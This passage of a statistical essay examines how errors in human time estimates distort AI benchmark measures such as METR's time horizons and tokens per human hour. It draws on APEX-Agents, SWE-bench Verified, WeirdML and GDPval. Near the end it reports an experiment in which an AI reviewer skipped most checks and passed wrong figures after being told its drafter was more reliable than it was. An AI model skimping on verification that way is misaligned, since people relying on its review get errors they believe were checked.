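Unlike most benchmark builders, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, checked their time estimates on a sample of tasks. The benchmark has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one, the AI has to work out a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a share price in a financial model and earnings in the annual accounts. Experts with an average of 12.9 years' experience wrote the tasks and estimated how long a professional would need for each. The estimates average 1.36 hours for banking, 1.69 for consulting and 2.40 for law.

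For 96 of the tasks, experts who hadn't written or reviewed them did the work from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average, compared with the task writers' average estimate of 1.70 hours.

The estimate for the timed sample was 1.70 hours and the work took 1.37, so the overestimate was 0.33 hours, or 24% of the actual time. Vidgen and colleagues report 0.45 hours, or 33%, apparently because they subtracted 1.37 from 1.82, the average estimate for all 480 tasks. That compares the timed sample with a different set of tasks that seem to take longer, so 24% is the better figure.

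An analyst can use a sample like this to correct the rest of the estimates:

> corrected time = estimated time × (timed hours in the sample ÷ estimated hours in the sample)

For the whole benchmark, this gives 1.82 × (1.37 ÷ 1.70), or about 1.47 hours. Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the models tested, used 1.6 million tokens per attempt and passed 4% of the time, so it used 40 million tokens per success. That is 22 million tokens per estimated hour, or 27 million per corrected hour. For this model, the low success rate affects the tokens per hour far more than the error in the hours does.

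The writers guessed too high, which is slightly surprising because someone who knows where every file is might be expected to underestimate how long a stranger takes to find it. The writers were trying to make hard tasks, and they could run AI models on their drafts and revise them in response. This may have led them to picture the slow, careful route through the work, whereas the people doing the tasks only had to reach an answer.

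A 24% gap between two averages is also a poor guide to the error on any one task. If a writer guesses one hour for one two-hour task and three hours for another, the average is correct but each estimate is off by an hour. The correction is useful for estimating the cost of the whole benchmark, but much less useful for a particular task.

Estimates of task time also leave out much of the time employers pay for. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who reported spending 47% of their time on core activities and the rest on meetings, administration, communication, learning and unproductive time. At that rate, an eight-hour day contains about 3.8 hours of the work that benchmarks measure.

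This matters most for counts of AI workers. At 200,000 tokens per human hour, a billion tokens a day equals the work of 625 people if each does eight hours of such work, but about 1,330 if each does 3.8. The higher number is right only if the meetings and administration were unnecessary or the AI's users do them at no cost, so it is probably too high. The 47% also relies on the memory of survey respondents who weren't researchers.

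### Annotators' estimates in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues that developers screened for OpenAI. The developers also estimated how long each fix would take, choosing from four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. An analyst who needs a single number for the 15-minute-to-an-hour range might use its geometric midpoint, 30 minutes, which can be off by a factor of two even when the developer chose the right range.

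Because the estimates cover tasks that METR didn't write, Kwa and colleagues used them to check their main result. On these tasks, the AI models' time horizon also grew exponentially, but it doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, it doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or about every 109 days if the trend starts in 2024.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post about the paper, offers as a reason that the annotators' estimates leave out the time it takes to become familiar with the codebase. As with METR's own issues, that time is a larger share of the total for short fixes, so leaving it out proportionally shortens the estimates for easy tasks the most.

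Suppose an outsider needs 30 minutes to learn the code before starting any fix:

| Annotator's estimate | Outsider's time including learning |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 37.5 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 150 minutes |

The long fix takes 16 times as long as the short one by the annotators' estimates, or four doublings, and four times as long by the outsider's times, or two doublings. If AI takes 280 days to progress from the short fix to the long one, its horizon doubles every 70 days by the annotators' estimates but every 140 days by the outsider's times, because those include half an hour of learning.

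The example shows how underestimating the time for every task can distort a trend as well as a level, since the trend is unaffected only if every estimate is too short by the same *factor*. Learning time may not explain the whole difference, because SWE-bench Verified also has different tasks and the models in the comparison cover a shorter period.

On short fixes, the token rate varies greatly with whose time is used. If an AI uses 200,000 tokens per successful fix, the short task in the table gives 1.6 million tokens per human hour with the annotator's estimate and 320,000 with the outsider's time. Which time to use depends on whether the AI would replace a maintainer or a contractor.

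### METR's estimates against the clock

METR compared its estimates with measured times on tasks where a researcher made an estimate before a baseliner succeeded. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. A single baseliner's time was within a factor of about three of the task's typical time, also in about 80% of cases. An estimate is therefore only modestly less accurate than one timed attempt, although averaging several attempts can reduce the error.

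A factor of four in either direction is still a large uncertainty. If METR estimates that a task takes 8 hours, the 80% range is 2 to 32 hours. An AI that uses 4 million tokens per success on that task could be using from 125,000 to 2 million tokens per human hour.

METR's check also can't cover many of the tasks that need estimates, because it requires at least one person to have succeeded at the task. Estimates may be worse for tasks where nobody succeeded, because whatever made the contractors fail may also have been hard for the estimator to see.

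METR thinks that most of its longest tasks are probably overestimates. The estimators don't have to be biased for this to happen. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks that really take 8 hours and 20 that really take 32. The estimator gets 80% of them right, guesses four times too high on 10% and four times too low on 10%. The tasks with an estimate of 32 hours will then be:

- 16 of the 32-hour tasks, with correct estimates
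- 10 of the 8-hour tasks, with estimates four times too high

More than a third of the "32-hour" tasks really take 8 hours, and the geometric mean of the true times in that group is about 19 hours. This happens because 8-hour tasks outnumber 32-hour tasks, so there are more of them to overestimate. Any suite with fewer tasks at the long end will have the same problem, and METR's has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A token rate calculated from the longest tasks will therefore tend to look too favourable to the AI.

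To see how much inflated estimates could matter, METR lowered every task time above eight hours to eight. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%, but some stayed above eight hours, which suggests that greatly inflated estimates aren't responsible for the long horizons. The test only addresses estimates above eight hours, so a two-hour task estimated at six hours would keep its inflated time.

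Timed tasks near the limit have the opposite error because of the success filter. The 16-hour task in the previous section is recorded at roughly 5.5 hours if any of four baseliners finishes it. If nobody does, a researcher estimates the time, and a perfect estimate would be 16 hours. The task's recorded time can therefore differ by a factor of about three depending on whether a single baseliner finishes.

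Mixing timed and estimated tasks therefore creates a gap in the data at around eight hours, where long tasks start to become interesting. An analyst who sees tokens per human hour fall sharply above eight hours should first check whether the fall coincides with the switch from timing to estimating. METR also revises its figures. In January it changed the human times for 26 of the tasks carried over from the 2025 suite, so anyone reusing its data should record which version they took.

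When ErnestScribbler's reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in human times, including the estimated ones, the confidence intervals on METR's horizons widened by only 14%, even though the times can be off by up to fourfold. Random errors partly cancel when an analyst fits a curve to many tasks, and the intervals were already wide because METR has so few long tasks. In a cost calculation for a single task, the error does not cancel.

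### Estimates by AI models

AI models can produce estimates at almost no cost. The creator of WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, couldn't afford to time people, so they asked four models how long each task would take a median AI researcher working without AI. In one task, a researcher has to train a program to recognise a shape, such as a star or a pentagon, among 512 points, some of which are noise.

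The models estimated the time a researcher would need to reach each of five scores, from 25% to 95%. They received the task description, details of the computer the researcher would use, the number of submissions allowed, and, where available, examples of code that had reached various scores. Even with this information, their estimates differed from one another by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

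The creator also estimated the time for three of the tasks before looking at the models' answers. These estimates were a third of the models' for a score of 25% and an eighth for 95%. The creator suspects that the models overestimate the hardest targets. A person with weeks to spend can work around the problem by simulating extra data, labelling examples by hand, or working out how someone generated the dataset. An estimate based only on the standard approach will miss these shortcuts. The creator was less sure that the models' estimates for the lowest scores were too high.

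This check compares one set of guesses with another, since nobody timed a person on any of the tasks. But the disagreement is large enough to make it very risky to divide by the models' estimates of human hours. Suppose an AI reaches the 95% score with 3 million tokens, and a model estimates that a person would need 80 hours. The rate is then 37,500 tokens per human hour. If a person would actually need only 10 hours, the rate is 300,000.

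Changing the hour estimates affected the level of the AI time horizon much more than its growth trend. With the models' estimated hours, the horizon doubled every 4.8 months and reached about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly three times METR's figure for the same model. Scaling the hours to match the creator's guesses cut the horizons by a factor of three to eight but lengthened the doubling time only to 5.7 months. The same scaling would raise tokens per human hour by the full factor of three to eight.

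In 2025, Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations with users and estimate how long a professional would have needed for each task without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated that AI had cut the time by about 80%. The estimates exclude time users spent outside the conversation, such as checking or rewriting the answer, so the estimated saving is probably too high.

Anthropic tested Claude on software tickets for which developers had recorded both a forecast and the time they spent. Claude ranked the tickets by how long they took almost as well as the developers' forecasts did, despite knowing far less about the projects. But ranking tickets is easier than estimating their hours accurately. If Claude tripled all its estimates, the ranking would stay the same, but every token rate based on them would be three times too low.

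Model-made estimates are therefore most useful for sorting tasks into short and long, or for filling gaps in a dataset after someone has timed a sample. The APEX-Agents correction would work for a model's estimates as well as for an expert's. Extending it far beyond the task lengths in the sample would be risky, though, because in WeirdML the gap between the models' estimates and the creator's grew as the targets got harder.

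An AI company also has a conflict of interest when it uses its own model to estimate the human hours that the model saves. Higher estimates make the product look better, so even an honest company has less reason to look for overestimates.

### Tasks that take weeks

METR extended its suite again on 20 November 2026. The new tasks have far longer estimated human times than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America, and some are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers the human times in an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining, which suggests that METR still combines judgement with timing.

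The human time for an open-ended task also depends on how good the result must be. METR, for example, asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. To give this task a human time, someone would have to decide how good a person's design must be, then estimate how long a person would take to satisfy a particular group of colleagues. Even with an accurate human time, tokens per human hour would be undefined for this task, because there were no successes to divide the tokens by.

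For very long projects, it is also unclear whose hours to estimate. Cotra points out that an hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a month of software work is quite practical to divide. Teams normally do projects that take years of labour, so nobody has much experience on which to base an estimate of how long one person would need, because one person almost never does such a project alone.

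Suppose one person could build a piece of software in six months, or about 1,000 working hours. A team of ten finishes it in one month, which is 1,670 hours of paid work because the team also has to plan, meet and fit the pieces together. An AI does it with 1 billion tokens:

| Human time used | Hours | Tokens per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 1,000 | 1 million |
| All the team's paid hours | 1,670 | 0.6 million |
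| The team's working time from start to finish | 167 | 6 million |

Cotra relays a colleague's proposal to measure a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. That might suit a time horizon, which is meant to measure serial work, but it would be badly misleading for costs because the employer pays all ten people. The right figure is 1,670 hours if the company would otherwise use the team, and 1,000 hours if it would give the job to a single engineer and wait.

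## The size of the random error in human times

If METR timed the same task again with different contractors, it would get a different human time, even if everyone did the job properly. One engineer might happen to look in the right file first, while another might lose an hour to a wrong idea. This random error can make a task look too short or too long, whereas leaving out failed attempts always makes it look too short. The random error shrinks as more people do the task. METR published an estimate of the size of this error in March 2026.

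### METR's noise model

METR assumes that each recorded time is the task's true time multiplied by a random factor:

> recorded time = true time × e^ε

Here, ε follows a bell curve centred on zero, and its standard deviation is the log spread, σ. METR puts σ at 0.78 for one successful baseline and 1.05 for an estimated time. Taking the geometric mean of *n* baselines reduces it to 0.78 ÷ √n. About 80% of values on a bell curve lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so 80% of recorded times are within a factor of e^(1.28σ) of the true time:

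| Source of the human time | σ | 80% of times are within a factor of | Range if the true time is 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 0.78 | 2.7 | 1.5 to 11 hours |
| Two baselines | 0.55 | 2.0 | 2.0 to 8.1 hours |
| Four baselines | 0.39 | 1.65 | 2.4 to 6.6 hours |
| An estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 | 1.0 to 15 hours |

METR rounds the figure for one baseline to 3 and the figure for an estimate to 4. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of baselines, so greater precision soon requires many more of them. Getting 80% of human times within 25% of the truth would take about 20 successful baselines per task, while HCAST tasks with any successes have three or four.

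METR uses an estimate only when it has no usable baseline, but under this model, combining the two would reduce the error. If their errors are independent, the best combination gives the baseline about 64% of the weight (on the logarithmic scale) and the estimate 36%. That lowers σ from 0.78 to 0.63, so 80% of times would be within a factor of 2.2 instead of 2.7. This takes no extra work if someone wrote the estimate down before the baseline.

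Another of METR's figures provides a rough check on the 0.78. For log-normal times, the ordinary average of *n* baselines should be about e^(σ²(1 − 1/n)/2) times their geometric mean. With three or four baselines and a σ of 0.78, the ordinary average should be 22–26% higher, and METR had reported in January that it would be about 25% higher.

### Where the two values of σ come from

METR calculated the figure for baselines from tasks that more than one person had completed. It used each task's geometric mean as a stand-in for the true time and looked at how far the individual times were from it. The usual formula for pooling such data is:

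> σ² = sum of (ln time − ln geometric mean for that task)² ÷ sum of (successes on each task − 1)

Suppose two people complete one task in 1 and 4 hours, and two others complete another in 30 and 45 minutes. The first pair contributes 0.96 to the sum in the numerator and the second contributes 0.08. Dividing the sum by 2 gives 0.52, so σ is 0.72. One pair gives little information about the typical spread, but a hundred pairs would give a fairly good estimate of it.

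METR found that a log-normal distribution fitted reasonably well and saw no clear sign that the spread changed with task length. The evidence is weaker for long tasks, because the data contain only successes and METR's contractors had at most eight paid hours. If a task has a true typical time of eight hours, the cut-off removes the slower half of the people. A spread of 0.78 among everyone would then measure as 0.47 among those who finish, so people may well differ more on long tasks than METR's figure implies.

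METR measured the error in estimates by comparing them with baselines on the tasks that had both, treating the baselines as the true times. But the baselines are noisy too. If METR didn't subtract their noise, 1.05 is slightly too high, and with two baselines per task the error of the estimates alone would be about 0.89.

In a comment on Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a statistician who works with METR remembered hearing that, for some of the tasks with both an estimate and a baseline, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the baselines. A σ of 1.05 would put 70% of them in that range. To get 60%, σ would have to be about 1.3, and the 80% range would be a factor of five. The March analysis is better evidence than this second-hand recollection, but the difference gives some idea of how uncertain the 1.05 is.

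The "true time" in this model is only the geometric mean that METR would get if an unlimited number of its contractors succeeded at the task under the same conditions. Timing more contractors doesn't help if they are the wrong people for a particular comparison. For issue 1 in METR's own code, timing a hundred contractors would give the contractor time to within about 11%. If that time stayed near 81 minutes, it would still be about 16 times what the maintainer needed, and the σ of 0.78 doesn't account for this difference.

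### From human times to a time horizon

METR's time horizon depends on all the human times in its suite at once, so the effect of noise on it isn't obvious. METR runs each AI model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

In this formula, *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50% whatever the slope. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks. The horizon for any other success rate *p* follows from the same two numbers:

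> horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 is the most useful example, although newer models have since overtaken it. It had the longest horizon when METR did this analysis, and it was so close to the edge of the task suite that its result depended heavily on the method. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours and its 80% horizon about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a *β* of about 0.6. With that *β*, the curve gives it a 91% chance of succeeding at a 15-minute task and a 37% chance at a 30-hour one.

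METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so few results show where Opus 4.6's success rate falls below half. Where the fitted curve crosses 50% therefore depends on its slope, *β*, which the shorter tasks largely determine. If the 80% horizon stays at 1 hour 10 minutes and *β* rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the 50% horizon falls from about 12 hours to 8.5.

METR demonstrated this by counting every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were better, because the curve no longer had to be shallow enough to fit failures on easy tasks. METR had also accidentally flattened its curves with a penalty on steep slopes, and fixing this in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

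Noise in the human times flattens the curve too. A 2-hour task recorded as 8 hours gives the model an easy success among the 8-hour tasks, and an 8-hour task recorded as 2 hours gives it a surprising failure among the 2-hour tasks. Success therefore seems to depend less on task length than it does. If a model's horizon is in the middle of the suite, the curve mostly pivots around the 50% point, so the estimated 50% horizon hardly changes and the estimated 80% horizon is too short. If the horizon is near the edge, the flatter curve crosses 50% further from the middle of the suite.

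Results from repeated runs are consistent with this. If every run were independent and the usual curves gave the right chances of success, an AI's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened 83% of the time. Tasks with the same recorded time must therefore differ a lot in how hard they are for a given AI, and errors in the recorded times may explain some of that difference. Running the AI more times on the same tasks can't fix this.

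### Why the longest recorded times are probably too long

The longest recorded times tend to be too high because short tasks outnumber long ones, and the noise model makes it possible to calculate by how much. Suppose true task times also follow a log-normal distribution, with a typical time *m* and a log spread *s*. The best guess for a task's true time is then:

> ln(best guess) = ln m + [s² ÷ (s² + σ²)] × (ln recorded time − ln m)

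The fraction in brackets is the share of the variation in recorded times that comes from real differences between tasks. If tasks typically take 1 hour and *s* is 1.5 (both invented), a recorded time of 24 hours should be read as follows:

| Source of the 24 hours | Best guess of the true time |
|---|---|
| Four baselines | 20 hours |
| One baseline | 12 hours |
| An estimate | 8.4 hours |

80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the truth, but that doesn't mean a task estimated at 24 hours has an 80% chance of taking between 6 and 96 hours. The correction for the rarity of long tasks would be smaller if the researcher had already allowed for it, or if METR had deliberately collected long tasks.

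METR has estimated the times for most of its tasks of eight hours or more, so overestimation seems a larger risk for those tasks than underestimation from the success filter.

### Adding noise in order to remove it

METR can't see the true times, so it can't simply rerun the analysis without noise. It can add *more* noise, watch what happens to the time horizon, and work backwards. Statisticians call this method SIMEX, for "simulate and extrapolate". METR applied it like this:

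1. Start from the known noise levels, 0.78 ÷ √n for baselined tasks and 1.05 for estimated ones. METR treats the SWAA tasks, which take seconds, as exact.
2. Multiply every human time by a fresh random factor whose variance is λ times the variance of the noise already there. Do this 200 times for each value of λ.
3. Fit the time horizon to each of these datasets.
4. Fit a curve of the form *horizon = original horizon × e^(kλ)* to the results.
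5. Set λ to −1 and read off the horizon.

Because the variances of independent errors add, the data with λ = 1 have twice the noise variance of the original data (λ = 0), and data with no noise would be at λ = −1. If doubling the noise variance raises the horizon by half, from 12 to 18 hours, then removing the original noise should lower it to 12 ÷ 1.5 = 8 hours.

For Opus 4.6, METR's correction lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. It depended a good deal on the type of curve and the set of tasks:

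| Curve and tasks | 50% horizon before | After removing noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual logistic curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | −36% |
| Logistic curve with the same slope for every AI | about 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | −6% |
| Weibull survival curve | about 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | −39% |
| Usual logistic curve, private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 5.3 hours | −26% |

METR puts the likely reduction for the usual curve at 25–40%. The three curves fitted to all the tasks give estimates of 8.4 to 12 hours before the correction and 6.8 to 7.9 hours after it, which is modest evidence that noise explains much of the difference between them. The shared-slope curve barely moves because a few badly timed tasks can't flatten it for one model alone. It also predicted results on unseen tasks better than any other curve METR tried, so there is a good case for using it even without SIMEX.

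METR warns against relying on these numbers too much. When it added one extra dose of noise, 95% of the simulated horizons were 0% to 150% higher. Working backwards, correcting for the noise would lower the horizon by 0% to 60%. Fitting a flexible curve without a fixed shape failed, because with extra noise the curve sometimes never fell to a 50% success rate. SIMEX also assumes that METR has the size of the noise right. If the true σ for estimates is closer to 1.3, METR removed too little noise.

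METR's eight-hour cap on task times reduced recent models' 50% horizons by only 10–15%. The cap should have a smaller effect than SIMEX because it leaves the errors on shorter tasks in place. Some horizons stayed above eight hours even though the capped data contain no tasks longer than that. Those models passed more than half of the longest tasks, so the curve had to continue past the data to reach 50%.

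Neither adjustment is large compared with the uncertainty METR already reported. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Dropping the 34 tasks that METR has made public reduced the horizon by 40%, about as much as removing the noise did. Nearly all of that reduction came from dropping the RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than noise in their lengths. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

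### How much the confidence intervals should widen

METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and runs, then refitting the curve to each sample. It treats the human times as exact. Moss also treated them as exact in a different statistical model of METR's data, and acknowledged that this made the intervals too narrow. Moss thought the effect "could be a big deal", but couldn't tell how much the individual times varied because METR's public data contained only the average of each task's successful baselines.

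ErnestScribbler's reanalysis widened the intervals from METR's own method by only 14%, partly because METR's random samples already reflect some of the noise in human times. A task with a badly inflated time appears twice in some samples and not at all in others, so its error makes the results vary even though METR never changes the time. Independent errors also combine by adding their squares, so smaller errors contribute relatively little to the total. If the remaining noise in human times causes an error 55% as large as all the others together, the total grows by a factor of √(1 + 0.55²), or 1.14.

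None of this reduces a systematic error. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This would happen if METR's contractors were all faster than the people one cares about by as much as a moderately fast contractor is faster than a typical one. The factor implies a log spread of about 0.83, close to METR's 0.78. Over 100 baselined tasks, independent errors of 0.78 would leave the average off by about 8%, but if every task had the same error, the average would still be off by a factor of 2.2.

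Treating human times as exact can also distort the results. Moss's model allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and the estimated differences are enormous. As a result, its 80% horizon for one leading AI model was about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42. The statistician who commented on the post suspected that Moss had mistaken noise for difficulty. If a researcher estimates a 2-hour task at 8 hours and an AI solves it easily, a statistical model that treats the estimate as exact will rate the task as unusually easy for its length. The statistician's own model handled estimated and timed tasks separately, and produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

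People analysing much the same data have estimated 80% horizons of roughly 5, 42 and 80 minutes, although they didn't all use the same version. The statistician's explanation is plausible, since timed tasks do have less noise, but testing it properly would require the individual baseline times.

### Why growth rates are more reliable than levels

In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time of the AI time horizon moved by less than 10%, even when the horizons themselves moved by a factor of 2.3. This follows from the formula for the curve. The chance of success depends only on *t ÷ h*, so if every human time doubles, every horizon doubles too. The doubling time depends on the ratio of two horizons:

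> doubling time = months between two AI models ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

Any factor that applies to both horizons cancels out.

Random errors also partly cancel, because METR tests all the models on mostly the same tasks. If a suite contains several tasks that are easier than their human times suggest, every model that can do them looks better. Kwa and colleagues found that errors in different models' horizons were highly correlated for this reason, and they were more confident in the trend than in any single horizon. In one of several tests of their forecast for when AI would reach a one-month horizon, they also multiplied every human time by a random factor based on how much baseline times vary. Their 80% range for that date was only about two years wide, though it assumed the trend would continue.

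For forecasts, an error in the time horizon matters much less than an error in its growth rate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A one-month horizon (167 working hours) is eight doublings away, or about 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon was only half as long, AI would reach one month 0.6 years later, because it would need one more doubling, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. At the faster pace METR has measured since 2024, 89 days per doubling, even ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 amounts to only about three and a half months of progress.

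The cancellation fails when the error depends on how long the task is. A simple way to describe such an error is with a power, *b*:

> recorded time = c × (true time)^b

> recorded doubling time = true doubling time ÷ b

The constant *c* affects only the level, while *b* affects the trend. In the earlier examples, giving the longest tasks to the fastest engineers makes *b* equal to 0.75, and leaving out the time needed to learn a codebase makes it 2.

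If 1-hour tasks are recorded correctly but 16-hour tasks are recorded as 12.4 hours, the doubling time looks 10% too long. Baseliners who are only 29% faster on the longest tasks would be enough to cause this, so the one bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test is a real gap in the analysis.

Random noise can also distort a trend if it affects some models more than others. METR's SIMEX correction changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 only slightly, but it changed Opus 4.6's substantially. If the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 12 hours in a year, the doubling time is 3.3 months. If the true endpoint is 7.6 hours, the doubling time is 4.1 months, about 22% longer. Over the period since GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, the same correction changes the average doubling time by only about 5%. This error therefore affects estimates of a recent speed-up much more than estimates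 of the long-run trend.

Changing the tasks can have a similar effect. When METR moved to its new suite in January 2026, its horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for the newer GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. With these shifts, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, or 18%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. ErnestScribbler adjusted the human times within one analysis, so the agreement to within 10% among those variations doesn't show how much changing the tasks would affect the result.

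## How errors in human hours change tokens per human hour

A time horizon pools the human times of a whole suite, so some of the errors in them cancel. Tokens per human hour divides by the human time directly. For a single task, the rate is:

> k = T ÷ (p × h)

Here *k* is the number of tokens per human hour, *T* the average number of tokens the AI uses per attempt, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the human time in hours.

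### What the formula assumes

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division with dollars in place of tokens. An AI that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average if the attempts are independent. If it never succeeds, the cost is infinite. The paper also assumes that a qualified expert nearly always succeeds, so it includes no success probability for the human. METR's contractors often failed, however, and an analyst who wants to count those failures should replace *h* with hours per success.

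*T* has to be the average over all attempts, because failed attempts tend to use more tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that eight models all used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them could solve than on the 230 that all of them could. The gap was under 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Models probably use more tokens on the unsolved tasks because they rarely stop when they should. If an AI succeeds 40% of the time and uses 1 million tokens when it succeeds and 1.5 million when it fails, it averages 1.5 failures per success, so each success takes 1 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.25 million tokens. Dividing the 1 million tokens for a successful attempt by the success rate of 0.4 gives only 2.5 million.

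Independence is a reasonable assumption for one task but not for a mixture of tasks. Zhao states the condition precisely: *given the task*, the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. An analyst who has only an overall success rate for a benchmark can go badly wrong, as in this invented set, where every attempt uses 100,000 tokens:

| Tasks | Human time | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|
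| 10 short | 1 hour | 90% |
| 10 long | 10 hours | 10% |

With an average success rate of 50% and an average human time of 5.5 hours, the formula gives about 36,000 tokens per human hour. But retrying every task until it succeeds would take about 11.1 million tokens and replace 110 hours of work, or 101,000 tokens per hour. Running each task once and keeping the successes would take 2 million tokens and replace about 19 hours, or 105,000 tokens per hour. Using the averages understates the rate almost threefold because the AI mostly succeeds on the short tasks.

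Retries also help less than you would expect from the average success rate of 50%. After a failure in this set, the next attempt at the same task succeeds only 18% of the time, because most failures are on the long tasks. METR's data show the same pattern, with far more all-or-nothing results than the usual curves predict. The formula can therefore be used for individual tasks, but not with a benchmark's average success rate and average task length.

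### The cost of checking

The formula also treats failures as free to notice. That is true if a program scores the result, but on most research someone has to look at it. If checking an attempt takes *c* hours, each success requires *c*/*p* hours of checking, and the AI saves only *h* − *c*/*p* hours of human work. The number of tokens per hour *saved* is then:

> k(net) = T ÷ (p × h − c)

In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts reported an average of 404 minutes per task, and monitoring software recorded an average of 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human expert's 39% of the time. On average, an attempt was worth 0.39 × 404 = 158 minutes of human work and took 109 minutes to review, so it saved 49 minutes. Tokens per hour saved were therefore 3.2 times tokens per human hour. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the experts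 before review, but only 1.39 times faster if someone reviewed every attempt and kept retrying until one was good enough.

Because the saving is so small, even small errors in the human time can greatly change tokens per hour saved. If the experts had needed 10% less time than they reported, the saving per attempt would fall from 49 minutes to 33, and tokens per hour saved would rise by 48%. The reported times are therefore the estimate's main weakness, although other experts validated them.

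These figures are harsh on the AI. A deliverable counted as a failure unless graders preferred it to the expert's, yet other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing work "acceptable but subpar". GPT-5 also dates from 2025. An AI with a 90% success rate and the same review time would save 255 minutes per attempt, and a 10% error in the human time would change the net rate by only about 17%. Review would still limit the gain. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates from the same data that 109 minutes of review would cap GPT-5's speed-up at 3.6 times even if it never made a mistake.

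Quicker checking isn't always better, because a checker can miss failures. If an AI succeeds 40% of the time and the checker catches 80% of the failures, the checker accepts 52% of attempts. Tokens per accepted attempt are then 23% lower than tokens per real success, and 23% of the accepted work is wrong. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked business briefs that another AI had drafted. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may behave differently, but they have the same incentive to skip checks. Checkers also differ in speed and consistency. On METR's internal issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 8 minutes to score an attempt, more than twice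 as long as maintainers, and that different contractors' scores agreed much less closely (correlations of 50–60%) than different maintainers' did (88–91%).

### Adding the errors together

Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction:

> ln k = ln T − ln p − ln h

An error in the human time passes straight into the rate, with its direction reversed. If *h* is 20% too high, *k* is 17% too low. When the three errors are independent, their variances add:

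> variance of ln k = variance of ln T + variance of ln p + variance of ln h

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, the most expensive of four runs on a task typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, although in extreme cases the difference was thirtyfold. A typical factor of two corresponds to a log spread of about 0.34. Now take one task on which an AI succeeds in four of eight runs and a single baseliner has succeeded, with METR's log spread of 0.78:

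| Source of error | Log error | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt, from 8 runs | 0.12 | 2% |
| Success rate, from 8 runs | 0.35 | 17% |
| Human time, from 1 baseline | 0.78 | 81% |
| Total | 0.86 | 100% |

There is an 80% chance that the estimate of *k* is within a factor of 3 of its true value. Running the AI 80 times instead of 8 only reduces this factor to 2.7, while finding three more people who can complete the task reduces it to 2. AI runs are usually cheaper to repeat, so the estimate can easily have a very precise numerator and a denominator based on one person's time.

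The total is slightly too low if failed runs use more tokens than successful ones, because an unlucky set of eight runs then has both a lower success rate and a higher token count. Both raise *k*, so the errors reinforce each other.

### Errors that all the tasks share

Averaging over many tasks removes most of the random error. If 100 tasks have one baseline each, the human times add an error of 0.78 ÷ √100 = 0.078 to the geometric mean of *k*. That puts the mean within about 11% of its true value 80% of the time.

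Averaging does not reduce an error that all the tasks share, such as timing newcomers when the AI would replace maintainers. On issue 1 from METR's own code, the contractor took 81 minutes and the maintainer took 5. If an AI uses 500,000 tokens per success on that issue, that is about 370,000 tokens per human hour using the contractor's time and 6 million using the maintainer's.

If the shared error has a log spread of τ and there are *N* tasks, the error in the average is:

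> total log error = √(σ² ÷ N + τ²)

With σ at 0.78 and a fairly modest τ of 0.3, the 80% ranges are:

| Number of tasks | Random error only | With the shared error |
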